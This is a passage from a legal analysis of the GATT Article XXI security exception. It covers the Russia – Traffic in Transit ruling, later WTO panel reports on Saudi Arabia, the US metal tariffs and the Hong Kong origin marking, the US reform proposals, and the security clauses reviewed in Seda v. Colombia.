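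Good faith also applies to the connection between the interests and the measures. The panel required that the measures be "not implausible" as protection of the interests the member puts forward (7.138). Under this plausibility test, a panel does not assess whether the measures work or whether the member could have chosen milder ones, since the member decides what is necessary (7.146).

Ukraine showed that the 2016 measures were a direct response to its trade agreement with the European Union, which suggested a commercial or political motive. The panel accepted this link but called it only a partial explanation (7.141). In its view, Ukraine's choice of the European Union over Russia's customs union was closely connected to the events that had led to the emergency (7.142). The 2014 measures stopped traders from evading the food ban that Russia had imposed in response to sanctions over the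 emergency (7.143). All the measures restricted transit from Ukraine, particularly across the border that the conflict had made insecure (7.144). The panel therefore did not find it implausible that Russia had acted to protect its security (7.145).

Much of this reasoning connects the measures to the emergency more than to Russia's security. The panel first required a link between the measures and Russia's security interests (7.138), then asked whether the measures were so "remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that a security purpose was implausible (7.139). The second test is much easier to meet, because retaliation against an enemy is always related to the conflict, whether or not it makes anyone safer. There was a closer link to security, since keeping lorries away from a border near the fighting has an obvious security purpose, but that does not explain why Russia distinguished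 between goods subject to import duty and goods that were not.

### A tariff to cure a trade deficit

The panel's test is much harder to meet when there is no armed conflict. Suppose a country that has run a trade deficit for fifteen years puts a 20 per cent tariff on machine tools and furniture from every WTO member. It declares the deficit an emergency and argues that it needs domestic factories for its defence.

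The country cannot end the case by citing Article XXI, because a panel may decide its own jurisdiction and must itself judge whether there is an emergency. A trade deficit is an economic difference between countries, so it does not qualify without a military or public-order crisis. The drafting history supports this. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, report that American officials changed "international emergency" to "emergency in international relations" to make clear that an economic emergency would not count. The defence would fail at this point, and the panel would then decide whether the tariff broke the country's GATT commitments (7.109).

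Suppose that a hostile neighbour has also massed troops on the country's border. This is an emergency, so any tariff the country introduces during the standoff meets the condition on timing. The country must still name the interest it is protecting. Keeping the ability to make weapons would qualify, but reducing the deficit would not, because that is a trade interest under another label. With troops on the border, a sentence or two of explanation might be enough. If the two governments had only withdrawn their ambassadors, the country would have to explain much more, such as which factories are at risk and what they supply to the army.

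The tariff on machine tools would probably pass the plausibility test, because arms factories need such tools and the country may not want to depend on imports in a war. The tariff on furniture probably would not, although the government might argue that furniture factories could make ammunition crates, and the panel's report gives little guidance on how far-fetched an explanation must be to fail. If the tariff on machine tools passed, an exporting country could not object that a subsidy would have worked better, because the country imposing the tariff decides what is necessary.

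*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog from the day the WTO published the report, applied the panel's approach to the American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. According to the post, the panel had set such a low standard for an emergency that any of several American military operations abroad would meet it. Connecting those operations to a tariff on metals would be "very difficult", even though the plausibility test was "pretty loose". If that is right, the test matters most when a government has a real emergency and invokes it to justify an unrelated trade restriction.

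### Whether the test was too weak

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, an economist and a lawyer, looked at the trade data that the panel had not used. They found that Ukraine's exports to both destinations fell steeply:

| Year | Exports to Kazakhstan | Change on previous year | Change in exports to Kyrgyzstan | Measures Russia introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $2.12 billion | – | – | None of those in the case |
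| 2014 | $1.07 billion | −49% | −24% | November: limits on transit of banned food |
| 2015 | $713 million | −33.5% | −26% | None of those in the case |
| 2016 | $400 million | −44% | −47% | January: detour through Belarus; July: ban on dutiable goods and banned food |

Russia's restrictions cannot explain most of the early decline. The first began only in November 2014, and Russia did not add Ukrainian products to its food ban until 2016. Ukraine's exports to other countries were falling too. The figures from 2017 are better evidence of the restrictions' effect, because Ukraine's exports then began to recover in other markets, including Russia, but not in Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.

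An earlier study that Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen cite estimated that the detour would add about 600 kilometres to the journey from Kyiv to Astana, and one or two days for lorries. It predicted that exports to Kazakhstan would fall by only $13 million a year, or 1.9 per cent. They fell much more in 2016, so Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen conclude that the study was too optimistic. But its estimate covered only the detour, so the July ban may account for part of the difference.

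The trade figures suggest that Russia's measures did harm, but they are weak evidence of its motives. The list of banned products is better evidence. The July ban covered whatever was subject to import duty, so it treated some nearly identical goods differently. Russia banned railway passenger coaches with a top speed between 140 and 250 kilometres an hour, which were subject to a 10 per cent duty, but let through coaches that could reach 250, which were duty-free. It also let through one kind of steel pipe with a heavy concrete shell while banning similar pipes without one. It is hard to think of a threat to Russia that would depend on such differences.

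Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen think the measures had economic and geopolitical motives, and may have been retaliation for Ukraine's turn towards Europe. Most of Ukraine's main exports to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were dutiable, so a ban on dutiable goods hit most of the traffic. They estimate that, at the Eurasian Economic Union's ordinary rates, Ukraine's leading exports would have incurred at least $70 million in duty in transit to Kazakhstan in 2013, and $6.9 million in transit to Kyrgyzstan. Russia could easily afford to lose its share of this revenue.

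Customs enforcement is another possible explanation. A lorry that enters Russia on its way to Kazakhstan can unload in Russia without paying duty, though the treasury loses money only if the goods are dutiable. Russia's demand for seals and registration cards fits this explanation, as does its fear of disguised European goods. But protecting customs revenue is an ordinary trade interest, so this too counts against Russia's claim that it was protecting its security.

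Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also argue that a complete ban on transit from Ukraine would have been easier to connect to security than a detour, and that the panel should have asked Russia why it had chosen the detour. This is less convincing, because a panel that treats partial restrictions as suspicious gives governments a reason to impose total ones. The detour is also the easiest of the 2016 measures to defend, and Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen themselves mention better security at the Belarusian border posts as a possible reason for it. The panel would have done better to assess the detour and the July ban separately. It could then have accepted the detour and demanded an explanation for the ban.

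Another possible answer for Russia, which the panel did not discuss, is that a country in a conflict may try to protect itself by weakening its enemy's economy, and banning the goods the enemy exports most serves that purpose. If this counts as protecting essential security interests, almost any restriction on an enemy's trade is plausible in wartime. If it does not, many of the sanctions that other governments imposed on Russia would also be hard to justify under Article XXI.

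The panel was also lenient about evidence. At the meeting that adopted the report, Ukraine complained that the panel had "made the case for the respondent". That fairly describes how the panel established the emergency, though it would have been somewhat absurd to find no emergency because Russia had refused to describe a conflict that everyone knew about. The panel had much less excuse for its leniency about the July ban. WTO panels have a general power to seek information, so it could have asked Russia why the ban depended on import duty.

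Russia would probably have refused to answer, since it had already cited paragraph (a) of Article XXI, on withholding information. The panel never decided whether a government may use paragraph (a) to avoid proving a defence under paragraph (b). Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen cite a 1991 proposal by the legal scholar Michael Hahn, under which a government could keep its secrets but might lose the protection of the exception. That seems a reasonable compromise for a case like the July ban, where a general explanation would not have revealed much.

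Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen criticize the panel's economics but accept that its legal findings fit the design of Article XXI(b). Their data would have mattered more under a full test of necessity, but that provision lets the member judge what is necessary.

### Whether the test has a basis in the text

The panel derived the plausibility test and the duty to articulate security interests from good faith, though neither appears in the text of Article XXI. It followed the text more strictly when it discussed necessity. Some governments had cited an earlier arbitration about bananas, in which the arbitrators reviewed a decision that WTO rules left to what a party "considers". The panel distinguished that case because those rules expressly placed conditions on the party's discretion, and it found no equivalent in Article XXI (7.147). A critic can fairly ask why the lack of express conditions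 ruled out a review of necessity but not a plausibility test.

The best justification for the plausibility test is that every treaty requires good faith, and the test helps a panel find out whether the government was honest. A panel cannot observe a government's motives directly, but if a measure has no believable connection to security, the government probably did not adopt it for security. The treaty text also gives the test some support, which the panel did not emphasise. The action must be "for the protection of" security interests, and a tariff on sofas may not be, whatever the government considers necessary.

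The requirement to articulate security interests is harder to justify. The convention in *Djibouti v. France* and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both expressly require reasons, but Article XXI does not, and the 1982 decision called only for members to report their measures. The panel could reply that a government relying on an exception in a lawsuit always has to explain why the exception applies, and that this is all it asked of Russia. That would justify requiring some explanation, but the sliding scale, though sensible, is the panel's own invention.

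### The American objection and the adoption of the report

The United States objected, conversely, that the panel should not have reviewed the defence at all. According to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Calls WTO National Security Ruling 'Seriously Flawed'* (2019), the US government also called the ruling "unpersuasive".

The panel does not appear to have intruded on Russia's security policy. It did not demand any secrets, question the choice of measures or order Russia to change anything. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about later cases. Once a panel can decide whether there is an emergency, it can also find that there is none, and a government may sincerely see a danger that a panel of trade experts does not. The broad definition of an emergency reduces this risk for governments that face a military threat. It does not help a government whose main worry is economic dependence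 on a rival, and the drafters of 1947 probably did not intend it to.

Stratfor's *Russia, Ukraine* (2019) reported in mid-April that neither Russia nor Ukraine had appealed. Either could have sought a more authoritative ruling from the Appellate Body, which could still hear cases. But Russia had won, and an appeal by Ukraine might have led to a worse interpretation of the article. At the adoption meeting, Ukraine said it was disappointed with the result but thought the findings did the WTO's dispute system more good than harm.

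WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. The United States could not have blocked it alone, because members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree not to. Adoption made the ruling binding on Russia and Ukraine, but not on later panels. According to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, it is unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach at all, as this one did. Russia could keep all the restrictions the panel had examined.

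Russia was pleased with the ruling, although the panel had rejected its argument that a panel could not review a security defence. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the Russian economy ministry welcomed the decision for its wider effects as well as its result, and mentioned the disputes with the United States over steel and aluminium tariffs. Russia was one of the countries challenging those tariffs, and it could now cite the ruling to argue that the United States could not justify them simply by invoking its security.

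## WTO rulings after 2019 and the United States' refusal to accept review

In 2019 Russia could cite a war next to its border. Governments that relied on the security exception over the next few years faced less obvious emergencies, or took measures that were harder to connect to one. WTO panels issued six reports on such defences between 2020 and 2022, and the defending government lost at least part of every case. None of the rulings took effect, because the losing governments appealed to an Appellate Body that has no members. The United States, which lost five of the six, has since proposed that panels stop reviewing security defences.

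### Saudi Arabia and the pirated sports channels

beIN, a Qatari company, held exclusive rights to show many of the world's main sports competitions in the Middle East and North Africa. In 2017 a pirate service called beoutQ began copying its broadcasts and selling them in Saudi Arabia, which had just cut all relations with Qatar. WITA, a Washington trade association, recounts that beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to act against the piracy and that Saudi Arabia brought no criminal case.

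Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which repeats the GATT's security exception. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *WTO*, a summary of the ruling, lists two main breaches. Saudi Arabia had kept beIN from enforcing its rights in the Saudi courts, and it had not applied criminal procedures to beoutQ, although the evidence indicated that people or companies under Saudi jurisdiction ran the service.

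The panel readily found that the break with Qatar was an emergency. It took no position on whether Saudi Arabia's accusations of terrorism were true, but treated the accusations themselves as further evidence of how far relations had collapsed. It also accepted that protecting Saudi Arabia from terrorism and extremism was an essential security interest.

In *Saudi Arabia* (2020), the WTO panel applied the plausibility test to each breach separately. It found that stopping Saudi lawyers from working for a Qatari company was not implausible as a security measure, because Saudi policy was to end all dealings with Qataris. But the panel saw no rational connection between protecting Saudi security and not prosecuting the pirate broadcaster beoutQ. Prosecution would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with beIN or any other Qatari, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other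 countries, with which Saudi Arabia had no quarrel.

This ruling shows that the plausibility test can defeat a defence even in a real emergency, and that the test favours a total boycott. The panel never asked how denying a broadcaster a lawyer would protect anyone from terrorism, because it was enough that the denial fitted a general policy of ending contact. Saudi Arabia might have argued that the piracy weakened a hostile country's business, but it had publicly denied that beoutQ operated from its territory. Qatar called the ruling a "resounding victory", according to Alghadeer TV, while Saudi Arabia said it had a strong record of protecting intellectual property.

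### Why too much steel was not an emergency

On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled on American steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The tariffs exceeded the limits the United States had promised and treated some countries better than others. The United States based its defence on the world's excess capacity to make these metals, much of it in China.

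In its report on China's complaint (WTO, 2022), the panel concluded that the United States had not acted "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The panel required a situation at least comparable to war in the gravity of its effect on international relations, and overcapacity fell well short of that standard. Third World Network reports that the panels reached the same conclusion in all four cases and recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with the GATT.

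The conclusion is hard to fault. Overcapacity was a real problem, but governments had been treating it as an economic one, including in a forum that the G20 countries set up for it in 2016. The American argument fitted the chapeau of Article XXI(b) much better, since a country may well need its own steel mills for its defence. But the exception requires one of the listed circumstances as well as an essential security interest, and the United States could not show an emergency in international relations. The item on military supplies would not obviously have helped either, because the American armed forces needed so little steel or aluminium.

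The panels therefore never had to decide whether the tariffs were plausible as protection of security interests. Under this approach, a government with a serious long-term worry about its industrial base loses at the first step, however honest and well supported the worry is, because such a worry is not on the list agreed in 1947 and a panel has no power to add to that list.

### How the Origin Marking panel read the clause

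The *Origin Marking* case, decided on 21 December 2022, concerned labels on goods from Hong Kong, which is part of China but a separate WTO member. After China imposed a National Security Law on the territory in June 2020, the United States decided that Hong Kong was no longer sufficiently autonomous and required goods made there to carry the label "China", but did not change the duties on them. The panel found a breach because products from everywhere else could still carry the name of the place they came from.

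USTR argued, as it had in the steel cases, that the words "which it considers" begin a single clause that runs through the chapeau and into each item on the list. The panel rejected this widest reading on grammatical grounds, for reasons that can be checked against the sentence itself:

- The United States agreed that "taken", in the third item, describes the action. But then the clause about what the member considers does not flow into that item, and the American reading makes sense only if one drops the word "taken".
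- The verb "considers" already has something to govern, namely "necessary". To make it govern the list as well, the drafters would have needed extra words, such as "and to be" before "taken".
- For the first two items, the United States connected "relating to" with "interests". If the phrase describes the interests, it cannot also be the thing that the member "considers".

According to USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, the United States had made the same concession about "taken" in Norway's case. It maintained that English grammar allows different items on a list to describe different words. This argument is hard to reconcile with the equally authentic Spanish text, which introduces the whole list with *relativas*, a feminine plural that agrees with *medidas* (measures), not *intereses* (interests).

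The panel was more confident than the 2019 panel, which had admitted that the grammar allowed the widest reading and rejected that reading mainly because of the list's purpose. The 2019 panel's view seems to fit the English text better. A reader will naturally connect "relating to fissionable materials" to the "essential security interests" just before it, and the later panel itself accepted that the phrase could be read that way. But the later panel's point about "taken" is strong, and it applies to the only item on the list that mattered in any of these disputes.

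None of the other governments that commented on the clause supported the American reading. Russia had argued in 2019 that a panel could not review its defence, but it now told the panel that the words "which it considers" did not apply to the list in the clause.

### Why events in Hong Kong fell short

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as a state of affairs "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. It based this definition partly on the French and Spanish texts, which refer to grave international tension. It placed relations between states on a scale from friendly to completely broken down. Most political disputes, including serious ones, are too far from breakdown to count as emergencies.

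This definition is wider than the one in the Russian case because the emergency need not involve defence, military or public-order interests, though the panel expected that it normally would. It is also narrower, because "heightened tension" is no longer enough unless relations have nearly broken down. The panel said that a war between other countries could count as an emergency for a member not fighting in it.

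The United States argued that the erosion of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong was itself an emergency. It submitted its own laws and official reports, press articles, and a statement by 21 governments condemning attacks on the press there. Several governments had suspended extradition treaties with Hong Kong or made it easier for its residents to emigrate. The European Union thought there were significant signs of an emergency.

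The panel accepted that many governments were deeply concerned, but examined how the events had affected relations between states. The United States and Hong Kong were still cooperating in several areas, and trade continued largely as before, apart from the labels and some export controls. No government had cut diplomatic or economic ties the way Saudi Arabia had with Qatar. There was nothing like the UN resolution that had recognised armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The panel concluded that there was no emergency and did not consider whether the labels were plausible as a security measure.

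A panel that measures the state of relations can avoid judging whether China had destroyed Hong Kong's autonomy, just as the Saudi panel avoided judging Qatar's links with terrorists. But under this test, a government that responds to a danger by requiring a label has less evidence of a breakdown than one that closes its border, so the more drastic government is more likely to have a defence. To some extent, a government can create the evidence for its own emergency. The panel could answer that it considers relations as a whole and other countries' conduct, but in the Saudi case much of the evidence was what Saudi Arabia and its allies had done.

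### Retaliation against a tariff called a security measure

China and Turkey put extra duties on American goods in 2018 in response to the metal tariffs, four years before the 2022 rulings. They argued that the American tariffs were really safeguards, which are temporary restrictions that a government may use when a surge of imports seriously injures an industry. WTO rules sometimes let exporting countries respond to a safeguard by withdrawing trade concessions of similar value, without first winning a case.

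The United States challenged both countries' duties, and panels ruled in its favour in August and December 2023. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reports that the panel in the Turkish case rejected the argument that the safeguards rules justified the duties. Those rules do not cover a measure that a government has "sought, taken or maintained" under another part of the GATT, and the United States had acted under Article XXI.

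This is consistent with the 2022 rulings that Article XXI did not justify the same tariffs, because the panels were answering different questions. In 2022 they decided whether the tariffs met the conditions of the security exception, whereas in 2023 they decided only which provision the United States had relied on, and therefore which rules applied. The United States had relied on Article XXI even though that defence failed. The panel in China's 2022 case had taken the same view and declined to apply the safeguards rules to the tariffs.

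The combined effect is still troubling, because a government that calls a tariff a security measure takes away other countries' right to respond quickly under the safeguards rules, even if its security defence later fails. Those countries have to win a case first. Letting them respond without a ruling would also be a problem. China and Turkey would have been deciding for themselves what kind of measure the American tariff was, and WTO members have agreed not to punish one another based on their own interpretations. Requiring them to win a case first would be reasonable if winning had any practical effect.

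### Appeals that nobody can hear

A panel's ruling binds the parties only once WTO members adopt the report, and they cannot consider adopting it until any appeal is finished. The United States has blocked all appointments to the Appellate Body for years, so no appeal can now be finished. Trade lawyers say that a party filing such an appeal is appealing "into the void".

Among these cases, Saudi Arabia was the first to appeal a panel report when no judges were available to hear the appeal. It did so on 28 July 2020, six weeks after the report, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020). The United States did the same with all five of its 2022 losses on 26 January 2023. China and Turkey then used this tactic against the United States, appealing the rulings on their retaliatory duties.

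On the day of the steel rulings, the US trade spokesman, Adam Hodge, said that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to threats to its security, and that the United States did not intend to remove the tariffs because of the disputes, Third World Network reports. The South China Morning Post's *WTO rules against Donald Trump’s metal tariffs in challenge brought by China* quotes the US trade office as saying that it would not "stand idly by" while Chinese overcapacity threatened American industries and security. The United States gave much the same answer about the Hong Kong labels. In 2025 President Trump raised the metal tariffs to 50 per cent for most countries.

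Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, counts more than thirty panel reports of all kinds that governments have appealed in this way, over half of them by developing countries. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, and members have also discussed making panel reports final.

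Even a working Appellate Body could not force the United States to remove a tariff, but it could let the winning country retaliate lawfully. China and the European Union can retaliate effectively, although small countries seldom can.

### The American proposals of 2024 to 2026

Besides blocking the rulings, the United States has tried to change the rule. In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions that would bar panels from reviewing a member's decision to invoke them. In December 2025, USTR called more vaguely for a "shared understanding" that would prevent second-guessing of security decisions.

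In March 2026 the United States said it wanted each member to decide for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. If a member invoked the exception in a dispute, the panel would report that it had done so, without reviewing the claim. This would go beyond removing the plausibility test, because a panel could not reject a claim of emergency even if the government making it plainly did not believe it.

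The United States gave several reasons for refusing review. It argued that security disputes are inherently political, and that bringing them to a trade organisation damages it as a place to negotiate. It also maintained that the treaty leaves judgments about security to governments, as many bilateral and regional agreements do. Finally, it argued that litigation is futile because no government would or should withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security.

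The worry about politics has some force, since a panel of trade specialists is an odd body to judge how bad relations between the United States and China are, and a ruling that a powerful member ignores may harm the WTO more than no ruling. The comparison with other agreements is weaker. Some, such as the US agreement with Peru, do bar review, but they do so explicitly. The argument that review is futile is partly circular when it comes from a government that has announced it will not comply. It also assumes that governments really consider essential every measure they defend on security grounds, and panels review the defence to find out whether they do.

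The United States objects to letting WTO members declare themselves developing countries to claim special treatment, because development can be measured. In a footnote to the December 2025 proposal, it argues that security is different because only a member can assess what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it considers necessary to protect them. These questions all come from the chapeau. The United States does not explain in the footnote why a member should also decide conclusively whether there is a war, which outsiders can check at least as easily as they can measure development.

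### Compensation without a ruling on security

In return, the 2024 proposal would let a country harmed by a security measure seek a rebalancing of trade benefits through a non-violation claim, which requires no breach. The complaining country must show that the measure took away a benefit it could reasonably have expected, usually from a tariff commitment. If it succeeds, the other government may keep the measure but should offer an adjustment, such as lower tariffs on other goods.

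Suppose a country has promised duty-free entry for steel and then imposes a 25 per cent tariff on security grounds, costing an exporting country $200 million a year in sales. In a non-violation claim, the panel would estimate the lost benefit without asking whether there was an emergency. The importing country might then cut its tariffs on the exporter's machinery or fruit by enough to make up for the loss. If it refused, the exporter could seek permission to withdraw concessions of similar value.

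This remedy is the most attractive part of the American position, and the American delegate suggested it as early as 1947. It would make a government give something up in return for a security measure without having to explain its secrets. It would also reduce what a government gains by using security as a pretext for protecting an industry.

But the remedy works much better for tariffs than for other measures. In *Origin Marking*, the panel noted that Hong Kong had not made a non-violation claim. Such a claim would probably have achieved little, because rebalancing would have required figures on lost trade. The panel had used none, and had inferred from how the labelling rule worked that it disadvantaged Hong Kong's exporters. Qatar could not have used the remedy against Saudi Arabia, because WTO members had long observed a moratorium on such claims about intellectual property. The remedy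 would not have helped Nicaragua against the American embargo either.

The United States did not repeat the offer in its proposal of March 2026. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asked whether President Trump's administration still considered non-violation claims the proper remedy and still offered the 2024 guidelines. Without them, the United States is asking other members to give up review for nothing in return.

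### Who would gain, and what members have done

Naidu objects that the proposed interpretation would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy. Every member could use it in theory, but she argues that only countries with enough political weight could sustain a security justification for large subsidies and tariffs, so developing countries should oppose the change. This may understate how readily smaller countries use such arguments, as Nicaragua did against Colombia in 1999. But whether or not a panel can review the measure, a small country that shuts out American goods on security grounds has more to fear from the response than the United States does.

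The United States would also be giving its rivals the same freedom. China could restrict mineral exports and declare an emergency, and the United States would have no legal argument against it. Washington seems to have accepted that risk, perhaps because it does not expect a WTO ruling to restrain China.

Naidu also points out that an authoritative interpretation does not need every member's consent. It needs a three-quarters majority, which is 125 of the WTO's 166 members. However, the WTO almost always decides by consensus, and its founding agreement forbids members to use interpretations to avoid the stricter rules for amending a treaty. Opponents could reasonably argue that removing all review of the listed circumstances would amend the treaty rather than interpret it, especially since several panels have found that those circumstances can be reviewed.

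In March 2026 the proposal went to the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, which did not adopt it. In June the chair of the WTO's General Council started a new phase of reform talks on decision-making, development, fair competition and "foundational issues", with dispute settlement discussed separately. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day council meeting that autumn produced no concrete decisions on reform.

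No later panel appears to have ruled on whether the security exception applied. A panel came close in January 2026, in China's case against American tax credits for clean energy. The United States had invoked Article XXI only for a rule that excluded certain foreign suppliers from its electric-car credit. Congress then abolished the credit and China dropped that claim, so the panel did not rule on the defence. It ruled against the United States on other credits, and in February the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

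According to Kanth's *WTO* (2026), another panel ruled in July 2026 that Turkey's extra duties on Chinese electric cars exceeded the tariff limits Turkey had promised. Australia's submission, DFAT's *Türkiye*, addressed the exceptions for health and natural resources. The next test could come from Brazil, which asked in November 2026 for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States blocked the first request, as the rules allow, and defended the duties as a response to harmful Brazilian policies. It cannot block a second request on its own, but it can still appeal whatever the panel decides.

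## How later treaties separate the trigger from the judgment of necessity

WTO members have not agreed to change Article XXI, but governments can choose different wording in new treaties. Some recent treaties keep the GATT's list of circumstances, some drop it, and a few specify what tribunals must decide. In *Seda v. Colombia* (2024), an arbitral tribunal reviewed the government's good faith even though the clause it applied seemed to require it to accept the government's defence.

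### Four choices for the drafter

Anyone drafting a security exception has to decide:

- who judges whether a triggering circumstance, such as a war, exists;
- who judges whether the measure is necessary;
- whether the government must give reasons;
- whether a tribunal may review the government's decisions.

A treaty can let one body decide whether the trigger exists and another decide whether action is necessary. WTO panels, for example, judge whether there is an emergency but let the government judge whether its action is necessary.

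The table compares five clauses. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints two of them, from the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among fifteen Asian and Pacific countries, and the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). The ICSID award in *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024) quotes the other three.

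| Clause | Key words | Who judges the trigger? | Who judges necessity? | What can a tribunal review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCEP, Article 17.13 | "which it considers necessary", then a list | The tribunal, if it follows the WTO panels | The government | The trigger and good faith |
| USMCA, Article 32.2 | "it considers necessary", with no list | There is no trigger | The government | Probably only good faith |
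| US–Colombia, Article 22.2 | As in the USMCA, but a footnote tells the tribunal to find that the exception applies | There is no trigger | The government | Good faith, according to the *Seda* tribunal; nothing, according to the United States |
| India–Colombia, 2009 declaration | Security decisions are "non-justiciable" | The government | The government | Not the merits of the decision |
| Germany–India, Article 12 | "to the extent necessary" | There is no trigger | The tribunal, with some deference | The whole defence |

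None of this wording requires a government to give reasons. The WTO's services agreement requires members to report their security measures and their termination, but not to give reasons for them.

### How single words move the decision

The RCEP clause follows the GATT closely but adds "national emergency", so it covers action taken in time of "national emergency or war or other emergency in international relations". The United States lost the WTO steel cases because overcapacity was not an emergency in international relations. Under the RCEP wording, a government could argue that an economic crisis at home was enough. A tribunal would then have to decide whether "national emergency" means a real emergency or any situation that a government has declared to be one. The second reading would hardly limit governments, because officials could create the trigger by signing a declaration.

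The RCEP clause also covers action "taken so as to protect critical public infrastructures", such as power and water systems. A government could rely on this wording to ban risky equipment from its power grid before the grid had been attacked, which the 1947 GATT list does not clearly allow. But a tribunal would have to examine the ban's purpose, which is harder to verify than when a war took place.

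The Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment, lets a party take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, "including those" relating to military supply or taken in wartime. The GATT has a similar list without the word "including", and WTO panels treat its items as conditions. The word makes the Energy Charter Treaty's items look more like examples, so a government could probably rely on an interest that is not on the list.

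The USMCA does not list the circumstances in which a party may invoke its security exception, Article 32.2. If the United States defended a tariff on Canadian steel under that article, Canada would have to argue that the United States had acted in bad faith or that the tariff had no plausible connection to security, because it could not win by showing that there was no emergency.

The German–Indian clause lacks the words "it considers", and in 2017 the tribunal in *Deutsche Telekom v. India* held that the clause was not self-judging, which India had not disputed. The tribunal said it would give the government some deference, and it did not require the measure to be the "only way" to protect security. Omitting "it considers" therefore does not have to lead to the very strict test that some of the tribunals in Argentina's cases applied.

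The *Seda* tribunal traced the American use of "it considers" to the ICJ's judgments in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*. The 1991 US treaty with Argentina still lacked those words, but the US model investment treaty contained them by 2004. The footnote appeared in the US agreements with Peru and Colombia, both signed in 2006, a year after the first Argentine award.

### The seizure of the Meritage site

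Angel Seda, an American hotel developer, planned the Meritage, a development with a luxury hotel, homes and shops, on 56 hectares beside the road from Medellín to its airport. The developers commissioned a study of the land's ownership over the previous ten years, which found no problems. In September 2013 Colombia's Attorney General's Office told the project's trust company that it had no record of criminal cases or investigations involving the land or its past owners. Construction began in early 2015.

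Until 2004 the land belonged to a company owned by Iván López Vanegas, a convicted drug trafficker. In July 2014 López told prosecutors that a cartel, the Oficina de Envigado, had kidnapped his son and forced him to sign the land away. Between 2004 and 2007 at least ten transactions involved eight owners. Prosecutors found irregularities in the deeds and seized the site in August 2016. They later argued that the study should have gone back to 1994, which would have revealed the connection to López.

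Seda and eight co-investors took Colombia to arbitration in January 2019 under its trade agreement with the United States, alleging expropriation and unfair treatment. Colombia did not invoke the security exception until February 2022, in its last written pleading before the first hearing.

### What each side thought the clause meant

Under Article 22.2, nothing in the agreement prevents a party from applying measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its own essential security interests. The footnote, like the one in the agreement with Peru, adds that the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" once a party invokes it.

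Colombia primarily argued that this made its defence non-justiciable, so the tribunal had to dismiss the case without any legal assessment. In the alternative, it argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, or could review only Colombia's good faith.

The United States, which could comment as the other party to the treaty, agreed that the defence was non-justiciable. It expected its treaty partners to act in good faith but thought that only governments could hold each other to this. When asked what an investor could do if a government used the exception arbitrarily, the American representative had no specific process in mind but suggested that the investor could turn to its own government.

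The investors accepted that Colombia could decide for itself what was necessary. They argued that the clause only prevented a tribunal from ordering Colombia to return the land, and that Colombia still had to pay for it. The tribunal followed the annulment committees in Argentina's cases and held that a measure covered by the exception is not a breach, so Colombia would owe nothing for it under the treaty. It added that tribunals usually award money for an unlawful expropriation anyway, so on the investors' reading the exception would have had no effect on their claim.

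### Why the tribunal reviewed good faith

On 27 June 2024 the tribunal ruled for Colombia. *Major Victory*, an announcement by Colombia's lawyers, Gaillard Banifatemi Shelbaya Disputes, describes the decision as unanimous. But the tribunal rejected the main argument of both governments.

The tribunal pointed out that states can expressly exclude review when they want to. India and Singapore had called security decisions "non-justiciable" in their agreement, and Colombia had accepted the same word in its 2009 declaration with India. Colombia's agreement with the United States contains nothing so explicit. The tribunal also reasoned that it had a role because a footnote required it to "find" something, even if the finding had "a defined outcome". It derived its power to check whether Colombia had used the exception honestly from the general duty to perform treaties in good faith.

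Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Colombia* (2024) called the footnote "even more striking" than the self-judging words, but the footnote made little difference to the result. The tribunal would presumably have reviewed good faith in the same way without it. This is a serious weakness in the award, especially as the tribunal had rejected the investors' reading partly because it left the exception with almost no effect. One possible answer is that the drafters meant the footnote only to confirm the clause, since it begins "for greater certainty". The footnote could also mean that a tribunal has no discretion to refuse the exception once it accepts the government's good faith. Neither is the most natural reading of "shall find".

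The negotiating history supported the American position. According to the minutes, the American representative told the Colombians that invoking the exception "is not subject to court review". The Colombians' recorded comments were about the GATT, and the tribunal thought the documents showed, at best, the intention of only one of the two governments.

The tribunal also refused to treat the governments' shared position in the arbitration as a binding interpretation. Colombia had originally asked for good-faith review but moved towards the American view during the case. The tribunal was concerned that letting two governments settle a treaty's meaning after an investor had sued could be unfair to the investor. That concern is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that the parties to a treaty decide what it means. The two governments could still issue a joint interpretation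 for future cases.

### How light the review was

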